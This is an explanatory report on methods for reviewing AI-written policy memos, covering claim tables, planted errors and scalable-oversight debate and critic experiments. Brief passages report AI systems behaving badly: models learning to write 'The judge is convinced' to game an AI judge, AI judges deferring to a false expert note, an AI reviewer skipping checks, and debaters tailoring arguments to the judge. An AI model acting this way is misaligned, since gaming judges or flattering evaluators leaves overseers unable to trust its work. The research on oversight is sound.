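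Results from other experiments are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three such techniques failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction. They changed their answers only in a minority of cases. Deciding first may have protected them from the computer's mistakes or made them too attached to their own answers. They may also have kept their answers because they knew the computer was right only 68 per cent of the time.

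For a policy memo, a reviewer could read only the question, such as whether the government should require licences for large training runs, and spend ten minutes writing down:

- the options she would expect to see, and how she would choose between them
- her guesses at the main figures, such as how many firms a licence would cover
- what would have to be true for licensing to work.

Her list gives her something to compare with the memo. If it includes a duty to notify the government and the memo does not, she will see the gap at once. Her guess at the number of firms also partly protects her from anchoring on the memo's figure of four. None of the experiments tested this, because participants chose from options the researchers had supplied.

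The method depends on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who has never heard of notification duties will probably not list one, and may feel reassured when the memo's options match her own. One who already favours licensing may write criteria that suit it. Reviewers may also dislike the method. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike designs that made them think harder. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that people did, and that they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A busy adviser may therefore start filling in the sheet after reading the memo.

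### Sources that are quicker to open

Reviewers may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers in hard mazes, where checking the explanation saved more work, but not in easy ones, where checking took about as long as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to understand and when a correct answer paid more.

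Their account fits the two kinds of error in the sample memo. A link to the exact page of the developer survey might cut a reviewer's search from 20 minutes to one, so she is more likely to check the source. A paragraph explaining why certifying airliners is a good model for licensing AI training would save her very little time, because she would still have to think through the comparison to tell whether the explanation was right.

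*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with sources. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw a language model's answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

| The model gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
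|---|---|---|
| An answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. A memo always comes with an explanation, so the second and fourth rows are the most relevant. In those rows, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six points without reducing agreement with right ones.

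The benefit was small because few people used the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, only 37 per cent of people who opened a source gave the right answer, compared with 24 per cent of those who had links but did not open them. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful to begin with. Some participants said they found an answer more credible simply because it had links, which is a good reason not to treat a full set of footnotes as a check.

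People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 per cent of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3 per cent). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reviewer can look for contradictions without opening any source, but a better-edited memo will have fewer of them, even if its conclusion is just as wrong.

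### A table of claims

A department can make sources quicker to check by requiring a claim table, which lists every factual claim in the memo beside the passage that supports it. The table should be filled in by the drafter, who is supposed to have read the sources already. For the licensing memo, part of an honest table would look like this:

| Claim in the memo | Passage from the source | What the reviewer learns |
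|---|---|---|
| 68 per cent of developers supported licensing | 68 per cent supported a duty to notify the government | The memo misreports the survey, and another option exists |
| Licensing cut serious incidents by a third | None, because nobody can find the study | The claim has no support |
| Section 14 allows the licence by order | The text of section 14, without its definitions | Nothing, until somebody reads the definitions |
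| Licensing would bring aviation's discipline to AI | None, because this is an inference | The memo gives no argument for this step |

Drafters who filled in the first two rows honestly would find both errors themselves. This may be the table's main benefit, but drafters lose it if they have a model fill in the table. The model may also invent passages or quote real ones misleadingly, so someone other than the drafter still has to open the sources.

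The blank in the last row shows the reviewer that she has to judge the comparison with aviation herself, because checking the facts about aviation will not reveal that the comparison is faulty. She can write down what makes certification work for aircraft, then ask whether the same conditions hold for AI training.

Checking AI advice step by step can help people find mistakes, but it can also lead them to reject sound advice. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports a study in which 233 people answered ten questions with AI advice, and some of them worked through intermediate steps with supporting documents. Those who did performed as well as the others or better on the three questions where the advice was misleading, but worse on the seven where it was right.

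The table should also record who opened each source, because a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to what she checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI to write code. Researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described, and only 2 per cent mentioned review by another person. If Deloitte or the South African communications department had kept such a record, they could at least have found out afterwards whether anyone had opened the sources.

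A claim table cannot list what the memo leaves out. It would have helped with the duty to notify only because the survey happened to include a question about one.

### How many claims to check

A long memo may contain more claims than a reviewer has time to check. Suppose that it has 40, of which five are false, and she opens the sources for ten chosen at random. The chance that she misses all five is

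(35/40) × (34/39) × … × (26/31) ≈ 22 per cent,

so she has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one of the 40 is false, her chance of finding it is just 10/40, or 25 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single false claim, she would have to check 38 of them.

The 78 per cent is the chance of finding at least one of the five false claims. If the reading of section 14 is one of them, she still has only a 25 per cent chance of checking it. She might find a wrong date, correct it, and send the minister a memo that recommends an unlawful order.

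She therefore has to check every claim the recommendation depends on. She can find these claims by asking whether the advice would change if a given claim were false. In the licensing memo, the list would include the reading of section 14, the number of firms, and the statement that no other option binds developers before harm occurs. It might not include the result of the invented study. She should make the list herself, because a drafter who has misunderstood the problem may mark the wrong claims as important.

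Checking some of the remaining claims at random is still worthwhile, because it tests how careful the drafter was. Suppose eight claims decide the advice and four of the other 32 are false. A reviewer who checks five of those 32 at random has about an even chance of finding a false one. If she finds one, it makes sense to send the whole memo back, since one false claim in five suggests that there are several more. If she finds none, she has learned only a little about the drafter's care.

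These figures hold only if she recognises a false claim when she opens the source. She usually will if the study is invented, but she is less likely to with section 14.

### Planted errors

A department can find out how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some. In 2008 Schroter and colleagues reported an experiment that did this with more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers. On average, the reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives an average of 2.6.

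The reviewers named only about three in ten of the major errors, even though they were experts in a field with published standards for what a trial should report. Some may have stopped looking for errors, or stopped listing them, once they had found enough to reject the paper.

Training has not helped journal reviewers much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that workshops, mentoring and feedback made no difference to the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise. These trials scored the quality of the report rather than the number of errors found. In the one trial that recorded time, reviewers spent nearly two hours on each paper with or without training, about eight times as long as the special adviser has for a submission.

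Airports routinely plant fake threats for security officers to find. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and tells the officer immediately afterwards that it was a test. Real weapons are very rare, which makes officers more likely to miss them (the low-prevalence effect). *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists three purposes for the system: making threats seem less rare, giving officers feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measuring their performance. In the United States, officers whose monthly score falls too low have to take extra training.

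In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the method with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the ordinary searches. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that always contained a T, with feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches and hardly ever reported one that was not there.

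Their second experiment matters more for memos. Students searched for either a T or an O, and they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that planting drew their attention to items that looked like the planted letter but did not make them inspect more of the display. If memo reviewers behave the same way, planting invented studies will make them better at finding invented studies. They may be no better at noticing a bad comparison, or an omitted option, which has no features to look for.

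Planting errors also takes time that a department could spend on something else. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planting targets in images with having two people examine every image, as Australian breast screening does, while keeping the workload the same. They used simple images and only seven pairs of observers. Planting made people report more targets, but in the more realistic of the two experiments it also made them raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing improvement in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. A reviewer whom planted errors make more suspicious in this way will send sound claims back to the drafter more often.

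The best reason to plant errors in memos is probably to measure how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose a department plants 20 serious errors over a year and reviewers catch eight of them, or 40 per cent. If they also catch 12 genuine serious errors, and genuine errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, then there were about 30 genuine errors and reviewers missed 18. The department can then roughly estimate the error rate and the share of errors that review catches, which it can't do by counting only the errors reviewers find. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent, so the number of genuine errors could be from about 19 to 63. If the planted errors are mostly invented studies, the department will also learn very little about how well reviewers catch reasoning errors.

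A planted error that reached a minister would be worse than most of the errors it was meant to prevent, so someone outside the review has to keep a list of the planted errors and stop the memo if reviewers miss one. Using old memos or practice copies would be safer, though reviewers who recognise a practice copy may try harder than usual. Reviewers should know that errors may be planted. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

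### A second analyst who has not seen the memo

Independent rebuilding is the procedure most likely to expose an omitted option. A second analyst receives the minister's question and the background papers, but not the memo, and writes a page with her own options, main figures and recommendation. Somebody then compares her page with the memo. If she proposes a duty to notify and the memo doesn't mention one, the drafter has to explain why he left it out. If she counts eleven firms and the memo gives a different number, at least one count is wrong.

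Comparing recommendations is less useful, because competent people can disagree about whether licensing is worth the delay. Reviewers can more easily resolve a difference in the options listed or the figures given.

Nobody seems to have tested this with policy memos, but some programmers already do something similar. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to rewrite part of the code themselves to check difficult logic when an AI had written the code. The study describes this practice but doesn't measure how many errors it exposes.

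In the closest experiments, two people searched the same image, and the results give reason to doubt that a second reviewer will catch what the first misses. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other usually missed it too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on second readers as inconclusive. Suppose each of two officials has a 50 per cent chance of thinking of a duty to notify. The chance that neither thinks of it is 25 per cent if their thinking is unrelated, but 50 per cent, the same as with one official, if they always think alike.

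Two officials in one department have often read the same papers and worked for the same ministers, so the true figure is probably in between. An analyst from another department, or one who has worked in industry, would be better than the drafter's closest colleague. She should also not ask the same language model for a list of options, since it may well leave out the same option.

Rebuilding a whole memo could take days, which would use up much of the time the model saved. Reviewers could instead rebuild only the list of options and the main inference, which they can't check by opening a source. That might take an hour.

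### Which procedure exposes which error

The table shows how well four of the procedures might work on the sample memo. It leaves out labels and general warnings because they don't point to particular sentences. E marks entries based on experiments with other tasks, and R marks entries based on reasoning alone. No entry has been tested on policy memos.

| Error | Deciding first | Claim table, with sources opened | Planted errors | Independent rebuilding |
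|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Unlikely (R) | Very likely (R) | Helps if similar errors are planted (E) | Possible (R) |
| Misreported study | Unlikely (R) | Likely (E) | Helps if similar errors are planted (E) | Likely, if the survey is in the papers (R) |
| Wrong count of firms | Possible (R) | Possible, if a list of training runs exists (R) | Doubtful (R) | Likely (R) |
| Misread provision | Unlikely (R) | Possible, with a lawyer (R) | Doubtful (R) | Likely, with a lawyer (R) |
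| Inference from aviation | Possible (R) | Possible, because the step has no source (R) | Doubtful (R) | Possible (R) |
| Omitted option | Possible (R) | Unlikely (R) | Doubtful (R) | Likely, if the analyst thinks differently (R) |

The entry for the misreported study is based on Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduced agreement with wrong answers. Their sources were all real, so the entry for the invented source is marked R, although searching for the cited study is about as reliable as any check in the table. The two entries for planted errors are based on results from students searching for letters, which are weak evidence about reading footnotes.

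Researchers have the least evidence about the errors that are hardest to find. They can easily score whether someone accepted a wrong answer to a factual question, but they would need agreed standards to score whether someone noticed that a memo left out an option.

### A sequence for a small team

A team of three could combine these procedures for an important memo. The times below are assumptions, based on five minutes to open and read each source.

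| Step | Who | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only the question, then write down expected options, criteria and main figures | Reviewer | 10 |
| 2. Answer the question in one page without seeing the memo | Second analyst | 60 |
| 3. Fill in the claim table | Drafter | 60 |
| 4. Choose the claims that decide the advice (say, eight) and open the source for each | Reviewer | 40 |
| 5. Open the sources for five other claims at random | Reviewer | 25 |
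| 6. Write out the main inference and the conditions it needs | Reviewer | 15 |
| 7. Compare the lists of options and figures, and settle the differences | Reviewer and second analyst | 20 each |
| 8. Record which sources the reviewer opened and which errors she found | Reviewer | 5 |

The reviewer has to finish step 1 before she opens the memo, and the second analyst has to finish step 2 before anyone tells her what the memo recommends. The drafter can fill in his table at the same time.

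The reviewer would spend just under two hours, and the three people together would spend four and a quarter. That is reasonable for a memo that could lead to a new licensing regime, but far too much for a routine grant renewal. Even more time could be worthwhile under Lijo's formula for checking time if a missed error would waste 100 hours. Teams would need to choose memos for this review based on how much harm a mistake would do, rather than how good the draft looks.

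A special adviser with 15 minutes could do a much smaller version. He could spend three minutes writing down the options he expects, ten looking through the two sources that matter most to the advice, and two asking the drafter about anything missing. If he chose section 14 and the developer survey, he would have a fair chance of learning that the order needs a lawyer's opinion and that most developers had supported a different policy.

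## Opposing arguments and AI critics as aids to the reviewer

A reviewer can read the sample memo's aviation passage twice and find nothing wrong with it. If a colleague then points out that there is no model to test yet when a licence to train is issued, the reviewer will probably see the problem at once. Flaws are often easier to recognise than to find, so a second AI could help by finding them for the reviewer.

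The idea of giving reviewers opposing arguments comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped the truthful side would usually win because lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### One adviser, two debaters or a critic

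Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI. In a third arrangement, an AI critic reviews a finished text.

| | Consultancy | Debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Researchers assign one AI one of two answers, which is wrong half the time | Researchers assign two AIs opposite answers | An AI receives a finished text |
| Exchange | The AI argues for its answer and the judge asks questions, often for three rounds | Each AI argues for its answer and attacks the other's, often for three rounds | The AI lists faults, and the writer may reply |
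| Decision | The judge picks an answer | The judge picks an answer | The reviewer decides which faults are real |

Someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). So is the reviewer of an AI-written memo, except that she often can't question the model. But a model writing a memo isn't told to defend a wrong answer half the time, as it is in the consultancy experiments, and this affects how well the experiments apply to memos.

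### What human judges got right

The early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to argue and judge difficult questions about science fiction stories. Judges could see only short quotations from the story, which the software verified as genuine. They chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two formats.

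*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection and somewhat stronger AI debaters. A second model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. This time debate helped the human judges, who also had verified quotations.

Two later experiments did not use the hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 68 people on claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half the participants held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Both debaters were GPT-4o and could cite scientific sources.

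Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Correct answers | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
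| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy each time, but the newest result is weaker than its headline claim. Carro and colleagues' percentages correspond to 53 of 92 judges being right after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy, a gap that could well be due to chance. The debate group also started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may only be a return to that level. Still, the improvement within that group was statistically significant.

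Carro and colleagues combined individual judgements into group votes, whose accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further. If several officials review an important memo, it may therefore be enough for each to record a verdict separately.

### A single adviser who is usually right

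In the COVID-19 experiment, only 49 per cent of people who started with the right answer kept it after a single adviser argued for the wrong one. But advisers were very useful when they were right. Across all those sessions, 84 per cent of final answers were correct, compared with 37 per cent when the adviser was wrong.

These figures can be reweighted for memos that are usually sound, for example 80 right out of 100. This assumes that reviewers would respond to a debate as these judges did, and to a memo as the judges did to a single adviser.

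| Out of 100 memos | Memo alone | Memo with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong memos accepted (of 20) | 13 | 6 |
| Right memos rejected (of 80) | 13 | 24 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 70 |

Debate halves the number of escaped errors but nearly doubles the number of good memos rejected. On these figures, it improves the overall share of correct decisions only if fewer than about 70 per cent of memos are right. It could still be worthwhile above that level, because rejecting a good memo may cause only a few days' delay, while accepting a bad one could put an unlawful order into force. The calculation is rough, because reviewers who knew that their memos were usually right might be less easily swayed by the opposing side.

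A department should save debates for memos in which a mistake would have serious consequences, or use the debate to decide what to check rather than whether to approve the memo.

### When the truthful side has the advantage

Debaters try to persuade, so debate works only if the truth is easier to argue for, as it was in the science fiction debates. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters argued better for both right and wrong answers, but the improvement was larger for right ones. With an AI judge, verdicts therefore became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. An opponent can help a reviewer reject a persuasive writer's false claim, but only if the opponent is about as skilled as the writer. A human colleague arguing against an AI-written memo may not be that skilled, since AI has out-persuaded even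 champion debaters.

The truthful side also has to find the right evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or quotation. In a third of them, the judge had stopped the debate too early, after one round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the reasoning that led to the verdict.

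The certified quotations probably helped too. If one debater says a character never left the ship, the other can quote the sentence in which she does, and the judge needn't trust either of them. Carro and colleagues summarise several later experiments in which debate helped AI judges little or not at all when they could see everything the debaters could.

Style can reduce the advantage of the side that is right in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, the researchers had one side use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early emphasis on a favourable point. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the culprit. Only 30 per cent of participants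 could say which side had used such methods. However, the researchers kept only debates in which the change had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary verbosity may matter less.

Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this large difference, because there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. Another experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), found an advantage for the second speaker. Most of the other experiments avoided any effect of speaking order by having both sides write at the same time.

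### Arguments too long to follow

Making an argument longer does not necessarily help a dishonest debater. Suppose an argument has 30 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check three. If she chooses them at random, she has a 10 per cent chance of checking the wrong step. If the opponent identifies that step, she needs to check only that one.

An opponent may be able to tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is wrong. He can then say only that there is a mistake somewhere, which is also what a dishonest opponent would say about a sound argument, so the judge is back to her 10 per cent chance. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated and have designed more complicated forms of debate to deal with them. But the experiments with human judges have avoided the problem by keeping debates short, and Khan and colleagues capped theirs at 900 words.

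*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce how much of the argument a judge must assess. Two models that disagreed about an expert-level exam question were told to look for the crux, the premise or inference on which their disagreement depended. Either model could change its answer. A weaker model then judged the result and was right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after an ordinary debate.

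Finding the crux of a disagreement about a memo could save the reviewer a lot of reading. Two models that disagree about licensing might turn out to agree about the danger and the cost, and disagree only about whether developers would move their training abroad. But the two models can also agree on a wrong answer, and then the reviewer sees no objection. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and reasonably good at judging their own confidence, and they did not test human judges.

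### Values and forecasts

The COVID-19 experiment is the closest of these to a policy test, but it used factual claims that experts had already checked. Participants judged how well masks block germs, not whether a government should require them.

*OmouAI* (2026) describes its system as the first to combine language models with formal argumentation specifically for public policy decisions. It starts from the observation that people in policy disputes hold different values and weigh the same evidence differently. Making their reasons explicit could help a minister see what she is choosing between, but that is a different aim from helping a reviewer catch an error. No published experiment seems to have tested whether debate helps people find known errors in policy memos.

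On a question of values, the outcome of a debate may depend more on the debater than on the policy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested models on subjective questions and found them more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. If the same model argues both sides of licensing and leans towards it, the case for licensing may sound better for that reason alone. Models also tended to choose the side that suited the judge described to them, so the debaters should not be told what the minister wants.

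Forecasts pose a different problem, because both debaters can argue well about whether licensing would drive developers abroad, but neither can show what will happen. The judge can still check whether the evidence each side cites is real and whether a similar rule had that effect elsewhere. She may reasonably finish the debate less sure than before, and the memo should then say that the effect is uncertain.

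Debate therefore suits the narrower questions in a memo better than its recommendation. The two sides can usefully debate whether section 14 covers developers who rent machines, because each can quote the Act. They can also debate whether the aviation comparison holds, because the opponent can name a condition that the comparison fails to meet.

### Critics in scientific peer review

An AI critic doesn't have to defend an opposing answer, so it fits more easily into ordinary memo review. Most of the evidence on how well AI critics perform comes from academic conferences, where reviewers also judge long arguments with no answer key.

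Human reviewers miss many flaws that critics could find. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw deliberately put into a paper. GPT-4, now an old model, could identify certain flaws of this kind. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at the 2026 AAAI conference, who received both AI and human reviews, preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors.

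False alarms can use up most of a reviewer's time. Suppose that 20 of 100 memos contain a serious error and a critic finds 70 per cent of them, but also alleges a serious error in a quarter of the 80 sound memos. It raises 14 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so only 41 per cent of its alarms are correct. A reviewer who learns this may start to dismiss the critic's objections without checking them, including the correct ones.

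The reviewer can check objections faster if she asks the critic to quote the sentence it objects to, state what would be true if the objection were right, and name a source that would settle it. For example, a lawyer can check in a few minutes whether section 14 excludes developers who rent machines, whereas the objection that the memo "lacks nuance" is too vague to check.

### A randomised experiment at ICML 2026

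In 2026, ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested rules for AI use on real reviews. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some of its reviewers and papers to one of two policies. One banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, suggest its weaknesses or draft the review.

The policy made almost no difference to the share of papers the conference accepted (27.0 against 26.5 per cent), to the scores or to reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer. The senior reviewers who oversaw them rated them slightly better, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and the extra length partly explained this difference.

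This is reassuring about using AI to read and polish, but nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether either policy led to better decisions. The experiment also did not test AI critics, because the permissive policy prohibited asking a model for criticism. It randomised the policy, not what reviewers did. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use.

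A department that lets reviewers use AI to summarise memos but not to judge them should expect similar rule-breaking. Reviewers said they broke the rules partly because of their workload and partly because they were unsure what was allowed. A busy special adviser's workload is at least as heavy.

### Errors that writer and critic share

An AI critic, like a second human analyst, helps only if it catches errors that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer and the critic each miss 30 per cent of serious errors, 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) get past both if their misses are independent, and 30 per cent do if they miss the same errors.

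The human and the AI are unlikely to miss errors independently, even if they think quite differently, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that half the errors are lookup errors and half are reasoning errors, and that the human and the AI each miss 5 per cent of the lookup errors and 55 per cent of the reasoning errors. Each then misses 30 per cent of all errors. If their misses were independent overall, both would miss the same error 9 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent only within each kind of error, both miss about 15 per cent of all errors, and nearly all of those are reasoning errors.

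These figures also assume that the reviewer accepts every correct objection. If she wrongly dismisses a fifth of them, 13 per cent of errors would escape in the first example, rather than 9. If instead having a critic makes her read less carefully, doubling her own miss rate to 60 per cent, 18 per cent would escape.

The problem is probably worse when the same model writes and criticises the memo. For example, a model may write that licensing is the only binding option because notification duties were rare in what it learned about AI policy. It will have the same gap in its knowledge when it criticises the memo. Asking it to be harsh will not fill that gap, although it may produce more objections on other points.

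There is some evidence that different models share habits of judgement. Baumann and colleagues used AI reviewers built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic to score 60 papers. The AI scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human reviewers' scores at only 0.15. AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike in wording and content than human ones. These results suggest that a second AI critic will add less than a reviewer might expect from a different model. They do not prove that the models miss the same errors, because two reviewers could also agree by both being right.

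AI reviewers can also be misled by presentation. When Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite the papers without any new research, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. The rewriting model had seen an earlier AI review of each paper, so it could address the criticisms in that review. An official does much the same thing by asking a model to fix the problems an AI critic found in a draft memo. The critic will then probably approve of the result, but its approval is no longer independent evidence that the memo is sound.

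An AI critic from another company, given only the minister's question and the original sources, is a better choice than the model that wrote the memo. It still shouldn't replace the human second analyst, who is more likely to know something that neither model has learned.

### AI judges and a false note

A department could also have a model decide whether the critic or the writer is right, but results for this are mixed. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adding a round in which the first model answered its critic largely made up for using a weaker AI judge. Models trained without a critic learned to write things like "The judge is convinced".

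More AI judges are not necessarily better. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of three copies of one model, a judge outnumbered by the other two gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (25.8 against 17.7 per cent). In panels that mixed models and personalities, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

An AI judge that can check the facts can still be swayed by what people tell it. Lijo's AI reviewer skipped its checks when told that errors were rare. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that did check. These models could run code, open files and search databases to decide whether another AI had completed a task. The researchers added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40 per cent of the verdicts that had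 been correct without it, depending on the judge and the kind of task.

In one example, the task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the work because the supposed expert had failed it in a note. In the two Claude models tested, 67 to 75 per cent of the verdicts that the note made wrong followed this pattern, in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Both models were also misled more often when they investigated for longer, so asking for a more thorough check may not help. Even a casual remark from someone who claimed only to have skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

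Policy memos often arrive with notes like this. If an official forwards the licensing memo to an AI judge and comments that lawyers have cleared section 14, the judge may see that the definitions exclude most developers and still approve the memo. False notes were usually more effective at getting sound work rejected than at getting faulty work approved, but they could do both. The simple precautions the researchers tried reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it, and they also made the judges ignore correct notes.

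An AI judge should therefore see the memo and its sources but not earlier opinions about them. The human reviewer should also read the AI judge's reasons, because a judge that finds the right evidence but then decides against it may still include that evidence in its report.

### A debate about the duty to notify

Whether a debate exposes the option omitted from the sample memo depends on the question the reviewer asks. If the reviewer asks two models to argue for and against licensing, the model arguing against it may defend a voluntary code or doing nothing, because those are the alternatives in the memo. The debate could be lively and well sourced without either model mentioning the omitted option, a duty to notify.

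She should instead choose the sentence that rules out the alternatives, "Licensing is the only option that binds developers before harm occurs", and have one model defend it while another tries to refute it. This gives the truthful side an advantage, because the defender has to rule out every other option while the opponent needs only one counterexample.

A capable opponent could propose the duty to notify. It could add that this would fix the problem the memo describes, that the government learns of dangerous models only when they go on sale. It could also cite the survey, in which most developers supported such a duty.

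The defender can fairly reply that a government notified of a dangerous training run still can't stop it, whereas it can refuse a licence. The opponent might answer that the law could let the minister halt particular runs, which would affect far fewer developers than licensing all of them.

By now the reviewer has learned most of what she needs, whichever side she thinks argued better. She knows that another binding option exists, so the memo's sentence is false as written. She can check the quotation against the survey, ask the drafter to estimate what the duty to notify would cost, and ask a lawyer whether the power to halt a run would need a new bill. The two sides still disagree about how much delay to accept for how much extra safety, and that is for the minister to decide.

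The whole exchange would fit into 900 words and take about four minutes to read. It would fail if the opponent never raised a duty to notify, which is quite possible if the same model wrote the memo. The reviewer could improve her chances by using a different model and asking it for five binding alternatives before the debate starts. Some would probably be useless, but judging the options in front of her is easier than noticing that one is missing.
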